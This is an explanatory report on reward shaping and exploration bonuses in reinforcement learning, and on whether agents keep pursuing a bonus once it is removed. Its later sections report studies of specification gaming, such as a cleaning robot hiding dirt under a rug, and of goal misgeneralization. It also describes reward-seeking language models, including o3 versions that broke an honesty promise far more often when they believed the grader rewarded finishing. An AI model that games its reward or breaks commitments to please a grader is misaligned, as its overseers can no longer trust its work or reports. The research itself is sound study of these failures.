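The form of the bonus matters most over long training. Potential-based bonuses leave the best strategies unchanged, so the shrinking lead in Generals.io is expected. With other kinds of bonus, the *Enduro* agent lost nearly all its points late in training, and the *Riverraid* agent with the undersized penalty also got worse after a good start. A short experiment can therefore exaggerate the lasting benefit of a potential-based bonus and miss the damage that other kinds cause later.

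Reducing a bonus's weight doesn't always help. The capture-the-flag defender did worse against both attackers with weaker bonuses, and the *Pokémon Red* agents did worse both with no exploration bonus and with ten times the normal one. On DoorKey-8×8, none of the three weights that Wang and colleagues tried for a random-network bonus raised success above 1%. Adjusting the weight may not help when a bonus rewards the wrong thing for the game.

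Much less is known about how these factors combine. The Atari study tested many weights but chose among them at 200 million frames, so it doesn't show whether a weight that is harmless early becomes harmful later. The evidence on capability in games comes only from *Riverraid*, and the Generals.io comparison covers only a small fraction of the best agent's training. For bonuses that reward facing or approaching a target, the closest things to matched tests involved the dogfighting agent, whose versions also differed in other ways, and a capture-the-flag defender that faced two scripted opponents.

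## How can a bonus guide learning without becoming the agent's aim?

A designer can fade the bonus out during training, arrange the bonuses so that they cancel out, set the bonus's weight based on the score, or give the bonus to a second agent that guides the first. All four approaches have helped agents in some tests. Several come with proofs about the best policy, but these are less informative about the policy an agent has learned when training stops.

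### Fading the bonus out

The simplest method multiplies the bonus by a number ζ that falls steadily from 1 to 0:

reward at stage n of training = score + ζₙ × bonus, where ζₙ = 1 − n/C until it reaches 0

C sets how long the bonus takes to fade out. After that, the agent trains on the score alone, so the policy with the highest score also earns the most reward. Behboudian and colleagues proposed this kind of schedule in 2022 and called it policy-invariant explicit shaping.

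If the bonus fades too slowly, the agent may settle into a habit and stop trying alternatives. In the earlier corridor example, a bonus of 2 per forward step made shuttling better than finishing. If that bonus fades over 1,000 episodes, shuttling remains the better strategy for about 430 episodes, until the bonus falls to about 1.14. By then the agent may have almost stopped trying the last step, and if it never takes that step, it can't discover that finishing now earns more reward. Designers often reduce random actions over the same period, which makes this discovery even less likely.

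The bonus can also disappear while the agent still needs it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* faded a random-network bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* so that it reached zero halfway through training. Over 20 runs, the agents did well at first, but their scores dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero. The scores never recovered in the second half of training, which was meant for perfecting them. Points in that game are far apart, so the score alone probably gave the agents too little feedback to maintain what they had learned.

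Fading did better in a wider test by Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), reported in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. They gradually reduced a random-network bonus on 61 Atari games, which worked better overall than a constant bonus and about as well on the games where a constant bonus helps. Their schedule ended at a preset minimum, which need not be zero. Most of the 61 games also give points far more often than *Montezuma's Revenge*.

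### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Novelty bonuses don't fit the original form of potential-based shaping, because they depend on everything the agent has seen and not only on its current state. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a simple way round this. They pay the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtract all of it. If the episode has N steps and Fₙ is the bonus at step n, the last step pays

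−(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

The division makes up for discounting, so each episode's bonuses add up to zero. Partway through an episode, the agent still faces a deduction for the bonuses it has already collected, but its next action can't change that amount. A later deduction will also cancel any further bonus. The best action is therefore the same as without a bonus, as long as the bonus at each step doesn't depend on what the agent does later. Most novelty bonuses meet this condition.

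A bonus that a later deduction always cancels can still help, because the agent takes a long time to learn about the deduction and explores in the meantime. Forbes and colleagues put the deduction at the end for this reason.

As a side effect, the agent may learn to avoid whatever it reaches late in an episode, because it receives small bonuses throughout and one large penalty at the end. In an exploration game, the places it reaches late are often the newest. A second version therefore subtracts the average bonus from every added reward, so that the added reward averages about zero on both ordinary and final steps.

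Forbes and colleagues tried both versions on DoorKey-8×8, with a bonus that shrank each time the agent revisited a square within an episode. The table shows how many steps the agents needed to finish the puzzle once training had converged.

| Bonus size, discount factor | No bonus | Plain bonus | Bonus taken back | Taken back, average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005, 0.99 | 35.9 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 36.4 |
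| 0.02, 0.995 | Not solved | 60.5 | Not solved | 51.8 |
| 0.025, 0.995 | Not solved | 62.0 | Not solved | 51.2 |

With the largest bonus, the version in the last column settled much sooner than the plain bonus, after 1.3 million steps instead of 6.1 million. With the smallest bonus, the plain bonus was slightly faster. Forbes and colleagues think the agent learned about the deduction before it solved the puzzle, after which the bonus no longer encouraged it to explore. They report the spread across 16 parallel copies of the game, not across separately trained agents, so the differences of a step or so in the first row may be chance.

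The method fails in long games. At a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 received 1,000 steps earlier requires a penalty of about 23,000. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, which comes from the same research group, agents trained this way on *Montezuma's Revenge* never scored a point. The enormous final penalties quickly led them to choose the same actions nearly every time.

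The group's next method, generalized reward matching, takes each bonus back after a fixed delay instead of at the end. In trial runs on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a delay of one step worked best. The agent then receives

Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ

so it gains from moving to something more novel than what it saw a moment ago, and pays for it on the next step. The penalties no longer explode, but little of the encouragement is left. Over ten runs each, both variants of this method scored below agents with an ordinary random-network bonus. The ordinary bonus can change the best policy and the matched one can't, yet the agents with the ordinary bonus played better.

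### Correcting only the bonuses that change the choice

The same paper therefore proposes a method that leaves most bonuses unchanged. The agent estimates its future score and its future bonus separately, as Burda and colleagues' agent did. If an action is worse for the expected score than the agent's usual behaviour, but the bonus would make it look better, the method cuts the bonus just enough to prevent this. If an action is at least as good as usual for the score, but the bonus would make it look worse, the method raises the bonus so that it doesn't.

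Suppose the agent expects 10 more points and 5 more in bonuses from its current state, a total of 15. One action would lead to 9 points and 8 in bonuses, a total of 17, so the method subtracts slightly more than 2 from that action's bonus to bring its total just below 15. If the action led to only 5.5 in bonuses, its total would be 14.5, and the method would change nothing.

The proof that this correction preserves the best policies assumes that the estimates are exact and that training never settles on a policy when changing a single action would clearly improve it. In practice, neural networks produce the estimates, which are poor early in training. One version therefore phased in the correction, so that the agents began with the ordinary bonus and ended with the corrected one.

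On *Montezuma's Revenge*, all three versions ended with higher scores than the fading bonus and generalized reward matching. The phased-in version also beat the ordinary random-network bonus over 20 runs. The p-value for that result was 0.038, so if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 26. Because several methods were compared on only one game, this is encouraging but not strong evidence.

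The phased-in version learned faster when it started with half the usual bonus. So the fading bonus may have looked so good early on because, as it faded, it passed through a better weight than the one it started with.

### Bonuses as estimates of what information is worth

All these methods start from an existing bonus and try to make it harmless. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, instead ask what a good bonus would measure. They treat learning as a larger game, whose state includes the agent's whole history h as well as its position s in the ordinary game. An agent that played this larger game perfectly would explore exactly as much as it expected to be worthwhile. For such an agent, the value of a position is the sum of two parts:

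V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

Here h₀ is the history before the agent has learned anything. The part in brackets is the value of information, which is how much more the agent can expect to earn from s because of what it has seen. The last term is the value of opportunity, which is how good s looked before any learning.

Most of the bonuses in this report are rough estimates of either the value of information or the value of opportunity. Novelty bonuses estimate the first, and bonuses for being near the goal or having the ball estimate the second. A bonus misleads the agent when the estimate is poor. For example, an agent rewarded for prediction errors earns a bonus for searching an empty part of a maze, which is useful because it narrows the search. It also earns a bonus for watching a television that shows random channels, even though that information can never raise the score.

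Lidayan and colleagues then put the bonus in potential-based form, with a potential that depends on the history:

F = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁)

If the potential Φ never falls and can't rise beyond some limit, the agent provably can't settle on a policy that is best for the shaped reward but not for the score. Such a Φ must eventually level off at some value L, and from then on the bonus is (γ − 1)L at every step, whatever the agent does.

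Suppose Φ is the number of squares the agent has ever visited on a map of 100 squares, and γ is 0.99. When the agent has visited 60 squares, stepping onto a new one pays 0.99 × 61 − 60 = 0.39, and stepping onto an old one pays −0.60. Once it has seen all 100, every step pays −1. (A constant penalty could still encourage the agent to end an episode early if its return stops there. Subtracting 100 from the potential removes the penalty.)

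A television could raise such a potential only until it reached its limit, so the distraction would end, but the proof doesn't establish how soon. With a high limit, the agent could stay in front of the screen for all of its training. Lidayan and colleagues report that a bonus of this form improved exploration in *Mountain Car*, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. *Mountain Car* is a far smaller problem than *Montezuma's Revenge*.

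### Making the score a constraint

Chen and colleagues allow the bonus to influence the agent only if it costs no score. In the terms used earlier, they look for a policy π that

maximises J_score(π) + J_bonus(π),
subject to J_score(π) = the highest J_score that any policy can reach

Under this constraint, the bonus can only decide between policies that tie for the best score. Since nobody knows the best possible score, they train a second policy on the score alone and use its result instead. The main policy trains on

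(1 + α) × score + bonus

and after each round of its training the method adjusts α:

new α = α − β × [J_score(main policy) − J_score(score-only policy)]

α rises when the main policy scores less than the score-only policy, so that the score counts for more, and falls when the main policy scores more, because the bonus is evidently helping. The step size β controls how fast α changes.

When α is 1, a point counts twice as much as a unit of bonus. If the main policy averages 80 points, the score-only policy averages 100 and β is 0.01, then α rises from 1 to 1.2, and the bonus's weight relative to the score drops from 0.50 to 0.45.

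Playing separate games for both policies in every round would take a lot of computation, so the two policies take turns playing, and each also learns from the other's games. Learning from the other's games works only while the two behave similarly, so the method limits how far each can move from the other in an update.

In a small navigation test, the agent earned a point for each step it spent at one spot at the top of the map, while objects scattered at random along a corridor at the bottom provided constant novelty. Agents with an ordinary random-network bonus got distracted in the corridor and scored less than agents with no bonus. Agents trained with the constraint scored the most. Their α fell during the first half-million steps, before they found the points, and rose after about a million steps, after they had found them.

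Chen and colleagues calculated the probability that one method beats another, averaged over all 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each.

| Comparison | Probability that the first scores higher |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bonus against no bonus | 0.49 |
| Constrained bonus against no bonus | 0.65 |
| Constrained bonus against fading bonus | 0.59 |

The first row agrees with Ali Taïga and colleagues' finding that novelty bonuses help and hurt about equally often. With the constraint, the bonus helps clearly more often, though an agent without a bonus still does at least as well about a third of the time. On the hard games, where an ordinary bonus beats no bonus, the constrained agents still did about as well as agents with the best version of the ordinary bonus.

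Chen and colleagues also searched for the best fixed bonus weight in each of several games, and the constraint still did better. In most games α rose during training, as it would under a schedule that fades the bonus, but in some it fell. In *Carnival*, a late drop in α came with a jump in the score, at a time when a fixed schedule would have been reducing the bonus.

The method's main weakness is that it uses the score of the score-only policy it has trained in place of the best possible score, and that policy may be far from the best. Results were also less consistent with Pathak and colleagues' next-state bonus, perhaps because the starting value of α and the step size suited the random-network bonus.

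### Letting a second agent collect the bonus

In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) train a main agent only on the score, alongside an auxiliary agent that learns from a shaped reward that includes the bonus. At each step, the auxiliary agent chooses the action with probability ε, and otherwise the main agent does. At first ε is 0.95, so the auxiliary agent makes nearly all the decisions. Later ε falls to zero, and the main agent plays alone.

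Both agents learn from every game, whichever of them chose the actions. Each update to the main agent accounts for how likely that agent would have been to choose each action. The auxiliary agent leads play toward situations where points are available, and the main agent learns from the points scored there.

Huang and Ontañón tested this in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, with ten runs per method. The agent scored 1 for each valid attack in one task and 1 for each combat unit it built in another. In the third task, it scored 1 for beating an opponent that played mostly at random, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The shaped rewards added points for steps such as gathering resources, constructing buildings and getting closer to the enemy base.

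| Training | Attack | Build combat units | Beat the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Short guidance | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Long guidance | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |

Short guidance lasted 1.8 million steps and long guidance 9 million. The guided agents in the table also skipped updates from batches of play in which they had received no reward. Without this rule, the average for building units fell to 2.95 with short guidance but rose to 8.31 with long guidance.

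In the unit-building task, agents trained with the shaped reward and agents trained with short guidance scored almost the same but played differently. The shaped-reward agents gathered every resource on the map before building any units, probably because the reward for gathering was the easiest to get. The agents with short guidance gathered and built at the same time. In typical recorded games, they had three units by step 890, compared with step 1,410 for the shaped-reward agents. This difference could decide a match against an enemy that attacked early, but the number of units built doesn't reflect it.

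Agents that received long guidance picked up the auxiliary agent's habit of gathering everything first, although they were never rewarded for gathering. They had learned to score points within games that the auxiliary agent controlled. But short guidance failed completely against the opponent, where the agents evidently needed more help. A designer therefore has to make the guidance long enough for the main agent to find the points, but not so long that the main agent copies the auxiliary agent's detours. The right length differed between tasks in the same game.

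### Letting the score choose the weights

Designers can also keep the bonus and learn how much it should count. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give it a weight z that can differ for every state and action:

shaped reward = score + z(s, a) × bonus(s, a)

Training works on two levels. On the lower level, the agent improves its policy on the shaped reward. On the upper level, the method changes z to raise the resulting policy's score. It estimates how a small change in z would alter the agent's next update, and how that update would affect the score. A negative z turns a reward for an action into a penalty.

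The method was tested on balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the score is −1 if the pole falls and an attempt lasts at most 200 steps. One test used a deliberately harmful bonus that subtracted 0.1 whenever the agent moved the pole closer to upright. Agents that used this bonus unchanged never learned to balance the pole for long. In the variant where the agent could vary its force continuously, two versions of the method with learned weights kept the pole up for about 180 steps, and a third for about 130. The weights on the bonus had become negative, so agents were rewarded for moving the pole closer to upright.

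When the bonus was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, a single learned weight worked better than a separate weight for each situation. Separate weights worked better when the bonus was helpful with the pole leaning one way and harmful with it leaning the other. In these tests the agent got feedback from the score right away, because an untrained agent drops the pole in almost every attempt. In a game where the agent hasn't scored yet, there would be no way to tell from the score which way to change z.

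DeepMind's agents for capture-the-flag, a team mode of the shooter *Quake III Arena*, also learned their own internal rewards. Hu and colleagues describe the method as another two-level process. Many agents trained at once, each on its own rewards for important events in the game, and match results determined which internal rewards were kept. The agents reached human-level play.

Designers can select sets of bonuses by how well the trained agents play in matches, without a formula for how a bonus's weight affects the score. But this removes only bonuses that make agents lose noticeably more often. It takes about 2,500 matches to distinguish a 52% win rate from 50%, so an agent could keep a mildly wasteful habit for a long time. The method also requires training a whole population of agents.

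In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) go further and learn the whole training reward. Their method ranks pairs of attempts by score, then trains a network to give the better attempt a higher total reward. They proved that, in games without randomness, if the new reward ranks all attempts exactly as the score does, each agent's best responses to the others stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria.

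If every failed attempt scores zero, an exact match in ranking requires the new reward to give every failed attempt the same total. A network that gives near misses more than hopeless attempts doesn't meet this condition, even though that is the kind of help a beginner needs. In grid mazes with several agents, the learned reward sped up training, but it sometimes reinforced pointless cycles of movement when the agents explored too little. More exploration reduced the problem.

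### What the guarantees cover

Bahrpeyma notes that there is much more theory on whether shaping preserves the best policy than on whether it makes that policy easier to learn. The methods above differ in how far their guarantees apply to a trained agent.

| Method | What its designers proved | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fading to zero | The best policy is the best one for the score once the fade ends | Enough training left to find it |
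| Taking the bonus back | The best policy doesn't change | Bonuses that don't depend on later actions |
| Correcting harmful bonuses | An agent whose training has settled plays the best policy for the score | Accurate estimates, and training that doesn't settle too early |
| A potential that levels off | The agent can't settle on a policy that is best only for the shaped reward | Enough time for the potential to level off |
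| Constraint on the score | Nothing, once a trained policy replaces the unknown best score | A strong score-only policy |
| Action guidance | Nothing, though the main agent trains only on the score | The right length of guidance |
| Learned or selected weights | Nothing | A score the agent can already reach |

None of these proofs covers agents that stop training early, as nearly all agents do. The methods without a proof aren't obviously worse in practice. The constrained bonus has the broadest evidence of any method here, from 61 games. Taking the bonus back has a proof, but it failed on the one hard game where researchers tried it.

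### If the score itself is wrong

All of these methods treat the score as correct, so if the score is flawed, they protect the flaw. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) shows this in a small simulation of a cleaning robot. The robot is supposed to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts squares without visible dirt. Covering dirt with a rug raises the count just as much as removing it.

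Osei added a potential-based bonus for getting closer to the dirt or the bin, to help the robot learn. The trained robot covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none to the bin. The bonus worked as intended, because it doesn't change which policy is best for the sensor's reward, and that policy can include hiding dirt.

To fix the behaviour, Osei subtracted 2 each time the robot covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some, and mixed in demonstrations of proper cleaning. The retrained robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei tested only one layout and didn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the demonstrations.

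In this simulation, the number of penalised events always equals the difference between what the sensor counts as cleaned and what the robot has delivered. Osei could write such a penalty because the simulation had only two ways to fool the sensor, and both were known. The designers of CoastRunners would have needed to know about the lagoon to write a similar penalty.

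## Does an agent keep seeking the bonus after it stops being paid?

An agent whose training has finished keeps doing what it learned to do for the bonus, because a typical game agent receives the screen as input, not the reward. The reward only affects how training changes the policy, so switching off the bonus without changing the policy doesn't change the agent's behavior. If training continues without the bonus, the agent may drop the habit. How quickly it does so depends on how much the habit lowers its score and on whether it still tries other actions.

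### Three meanings of pursuing a bonus

People who say that an agent pursues its bonus may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour earns the bonus | It collects more bonus than an agent trained on the score alone |
| The agent has a lasting tendency toward the rewarded thing | It still goes for that thing in new situations, where doing so earns nothing or costs points |
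| The agent represents reward itself and seeks it | Its behaviour changes when its information about what earns reward changes, and nothing else does |

Most of the cases in earlier sections support only the claim that the behaviour earned the bonus. For example, the StarCraft II agents let enemy shields grow back while damage still earned a bonus, but this doesn't show what they would have done once damage stopped earning it.

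Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, similarly distinguishes reward hacking, where a model gets high reward through actions its designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, where it reasons about what would earn reward and acts on that. The boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners was reward hacking, but Meinke argues that it can't have been reward-seeking because it had no concept of a reward.

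### If training continues without the bonus

An agent that stores an estimate of each action's return gradually stops seeking a bonus after it is removed, because each update without the bonus lowers the estimate. Suppose an agent has earned 0.5 per step for standing still and facing the ball, with a discount factor of 0.99. It estimates the return from standing still at 50 and correctly estimates the return from going to score at 10. The bonus then stops. If each update moves an estimate 10% of the way toward its new target, which is now 0.99 times the old estimate, the estimate for standing still falls by only 0.1% per update. The agent needs about 1,600 updates before scoring looks better. If the estimate of 50 had come from a one-time bonus, the agent would need only 16 updates, because the new target would be 0.

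An agent like Lample and Chaplot's would take longer to stop seeking the bonus, because it also learns from a memory of its million most recent frames. The old bonuses stay in that memory until new frames replace them.

Other agents learn by comparing attempts and making the better ones more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to describe how traits spread in this kind of training. In its simplest form, the equation relates the change in how common a trait is to the covariance between the trait and the reward. In the paper's example, a small artificial policy was rewarded only for the quality of each action. A trait that did not affect the reward still became more common when it tended to accompany good actions, and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones.

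For a habit that appears in a share p of attempts, the covariance with the score is

p(1 − p) × (average score with the habit − average score without it)

Suppose the habit lowers the average score by 0.2. If half of all attempts show the habit, its covariance with the score is −0.05. If 99% show it, the covariance is −0.002, so the habit starts to fade about 25 times more slowly. If every attempt shows it, the covariance is zero, and the habit stays however much it lowers the score. The covariance is also zero for a habit that doesn't affect the score, so training on the score doesn't discourage that habit either.

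Some agents in earlier sections kept training after a reward ended. The humanoid footballers kept their running skills after the reward for imitating recordings ended, as one would expect, because running helps win matches. The *Montezuma's Revenge* agents' scores fell as their novelty bonus faded to zero. But these results concern skill and score, not how much of the rewarded behaviour remained. A direct test would train agents with a bonus, remove it, and compare how often they still did what it had rewarded with how often agents that had never received the bonus did the same thing.

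### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence from games for lasting tendencies. It used CoinRun, a platform game. The player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. Nothing else is rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so they couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes.

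The researchers then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

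Counting coins alone can hide the problem, because an agent running right will often bump into the coin. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead came from avoiding monsters and lava, and notes that the agent kept moving right past the coin. Langosco and colleagues similarly worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents hit the coin slightly more often than that, so it may have had a small influence.

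The agents could have learned either to run right or to head for the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agents reached it 114 times and kept going through it every time.

The agents also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and is used in training to evaluate the policy's actions. Its estimates were highest just beside the wall, and across 950 images they did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present. The critic is the closest thing in such an agent to a representation of reward, yet the policy took the agent straight past the spot where the critic's estimates were highest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agent was seeking reward as such.

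Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has simply broken down. On a 20-by-20 grid, they compared how well a path was explained by an agent heading for a particular square and by one following a fixed reflex based on the square in front of it. When the goal had moved and the path led to its old position, the path was millions of times more likely under the first explanation. When the path was mostly random wandering, the reflex explained it better. They generated these paths by rule instead of taking them from trained agents, and the calculation becomes impractical in large games.

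### A cue, not a bonus

The CoinRun agents trained on the game score alone, with no bonus for running right, but running right coincided with scoring in every training level. The experiment shows that an agent can acquire a lasting tendency to do something that was never itself rewarded. A bonus for each step to the right would probably have strengthened the tendency, but the experiment didn't test by how much.

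Another test by Langosco and colleagues is closer to an event bonus. Agents collected keys in a maze and used each one to open a chest, and only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key an agent collected could be used to earn reward. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. Half the keys were therefore useless, yet the agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

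Designers often add a bonus for steps like collecting keys. The agents came to overvalue keys without such a bonus, so an agent that hoards keys after training with a key bonus might have hoarded them anyway. Only a comparison with an agent trained on the score alone could show whether the bonus caused the hoarding.

Potential-based shaping doesn't prevent this. Suppose the designer of CoinRun had added a potential that rises toward the right and returns to zero when the episode ends. In the training levels, running to the end and going to the coin lead to the same place, so both policies are optimal without the bonus. The shaping guarantee means that both remain optimal with it, but doesn't determine which one the agent learns or what the agent will do in a level unlike any it trained on.

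Breaking the link between cue and score during training did help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the 100,000 training levels, agents went for the coin far more often in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then handled coins placed anywhere. Sometimes training needs more variety. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents still headed for the corner unless the cheese had been placed across quite a large area around it during training.

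By analogy, a designer worried that an agent will keep seeking a bonus after it is removed could include some training levels where the rewarded thing is present but pursuing it loses points.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner gave a general reason to expect results like these. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, it would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat pizza. Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action without necessarily making the agent seek reward.

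The arithmetic of a simple learning algorithm, REINFORCE, shows what this means. Suppose an agent at a fork turns right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a number that training adjusts. At θ = 0 the probability is 50%. The agent turns right and receives a reward of 10. The algorithm changes θ by

learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of turning right)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the agent now turns right 62% of the time. The reward acted only as a multiplier, and nothing in the agent refers to the 10 or to reward at all.

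If the reward then stops, the next right turn changes θ by 0.1 × 0 × 0.38 = 0, so the probability stays at 62%. (Algorithms with a critic do react for a while, because the reward falls short of the critic's estimate, until the estimate catches up.)

On this view, an agent can learn to seek reward itself only if its network already contains a representation of reward that sometimes guides its actions, which training can then strengthen. An agent that has seen only the pixels of a platform game is unlikely to develop such a representation, and its habits concern the coins, walls and monsters it has seen.

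### Replies to Turner

The main objection to Turner's argument is that it covers too few kinds of agent. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts the writer gwern's reply to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Programs that plan are the clearest case. For example, a football program might have a model of the game and a formula for its reward, and search before each move for the plan that earns the most reward. If someone deletes the facing bonus from the formula, the program stops facing the ball for its own sake at the next move, with no retraining.

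In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without planning. The essay still applies to the CoinRun agents, which were trained with PPO. Lample and Chaplot's Doom agent falls between these methods and a planner. It chooses the action with the highest predicted return, but its predictions come from past training, so it would keep seeking a bonus after it was removed until new experience corrected those predictions.

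Some of the dispute is about words. Every reinforcement-learning algorithm is designed to raise reward. Whether the policy it produces also aims at reward is a separate question, and Turner's argument is only about the policy.

*Physics of RL*, another reply built around a toy mathematical model, accepts Turner's picture of how reward works but asks what reward would strengthen in a more capable agent. It grants that an agent can earn high reward without ever representing reward, at the extreme by memorising a good action for every situation. But suppose a language model thinks about its grader (the program that marks its work) in 1% of its attempts, and that those attempts succeed 60% of the time, against 50% for the rest. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success rate, the odds that an attempt includes such thinking rise by a fifth each round, and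 more than half of all attempts include it after about 25 rounds.

That would not happen if the agent's ordinary skill at the task improved fast enough to close the gap first, as it easily might in a single game. With many different tasks, each gets less practice, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards may be useful in all of them, so the essay predicts that more varied training favours reward-seeking. The essay describes its assumptions as unrealistic, for instance that getting better at a task the ordinary way doesn't help an agent that thinks about reward. Commenters objected that thinking about reward puts an agent at some disadvantage, which the essay leaves out, and that motives specific to one task might be easier to learn.

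### Language models and their graders

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested language models directly for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model trying to please its grader behaves the same as one trying to do what its developers want whenever the grader and the developers favour the same thing, so they changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader favours one style of programming and users favour the opposite style, while the other learned the reverse. If both copies follow what they believe the grader favours, they should program in opposite styles.

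They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
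| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the earlier version and by about 68 in the late one. Across 14 programming tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, though general suggestibility would have shifted those too.

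Only the model's information about reward differed between the two copies, so this experiment provides evidence that the CoinRun experiments could not. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and they can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one side. The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

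Van der Weij and colleagues are studying the more general question of why training makes some traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures behind such changes. It could in principle help show whether a trait spread because it earned reward or because it occurred alongside something else that did.

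### Between language models and game agents

There are good reasons not to apply the o3 results to game agents. A language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and training before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen what it learned from that text. A Doom agent that starts with random parameters and receives only pixels has no such knowledge to strengthen. Researchers also couldn't repeat the o3 experiment on it, because it can't learn from documents that its bonus has changed.

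A designer could run a crude version of this test by including the current rate of each bonus in the agent's input and varying the rates during training. If the agent then stopped facing the ball whenever the displayed rate for doing so fell to zero, it would at least be using information about reward. But it might have learned only to go and score when a certain number appears on the screen.

Game results may not carry over to language models. In CoinRun, a few levels with the coin elsewhere were enough to expose the agent's habit of running right, because it lost reward there. A model that seeks reward and correctly guesses what the grader favours loses no reward in any training task, so Højmark and colleagues expect that more varied tasks won't remove its reward-seeking. If the prediction in *Physics of RL* is right, the added variety could even strengthen it.
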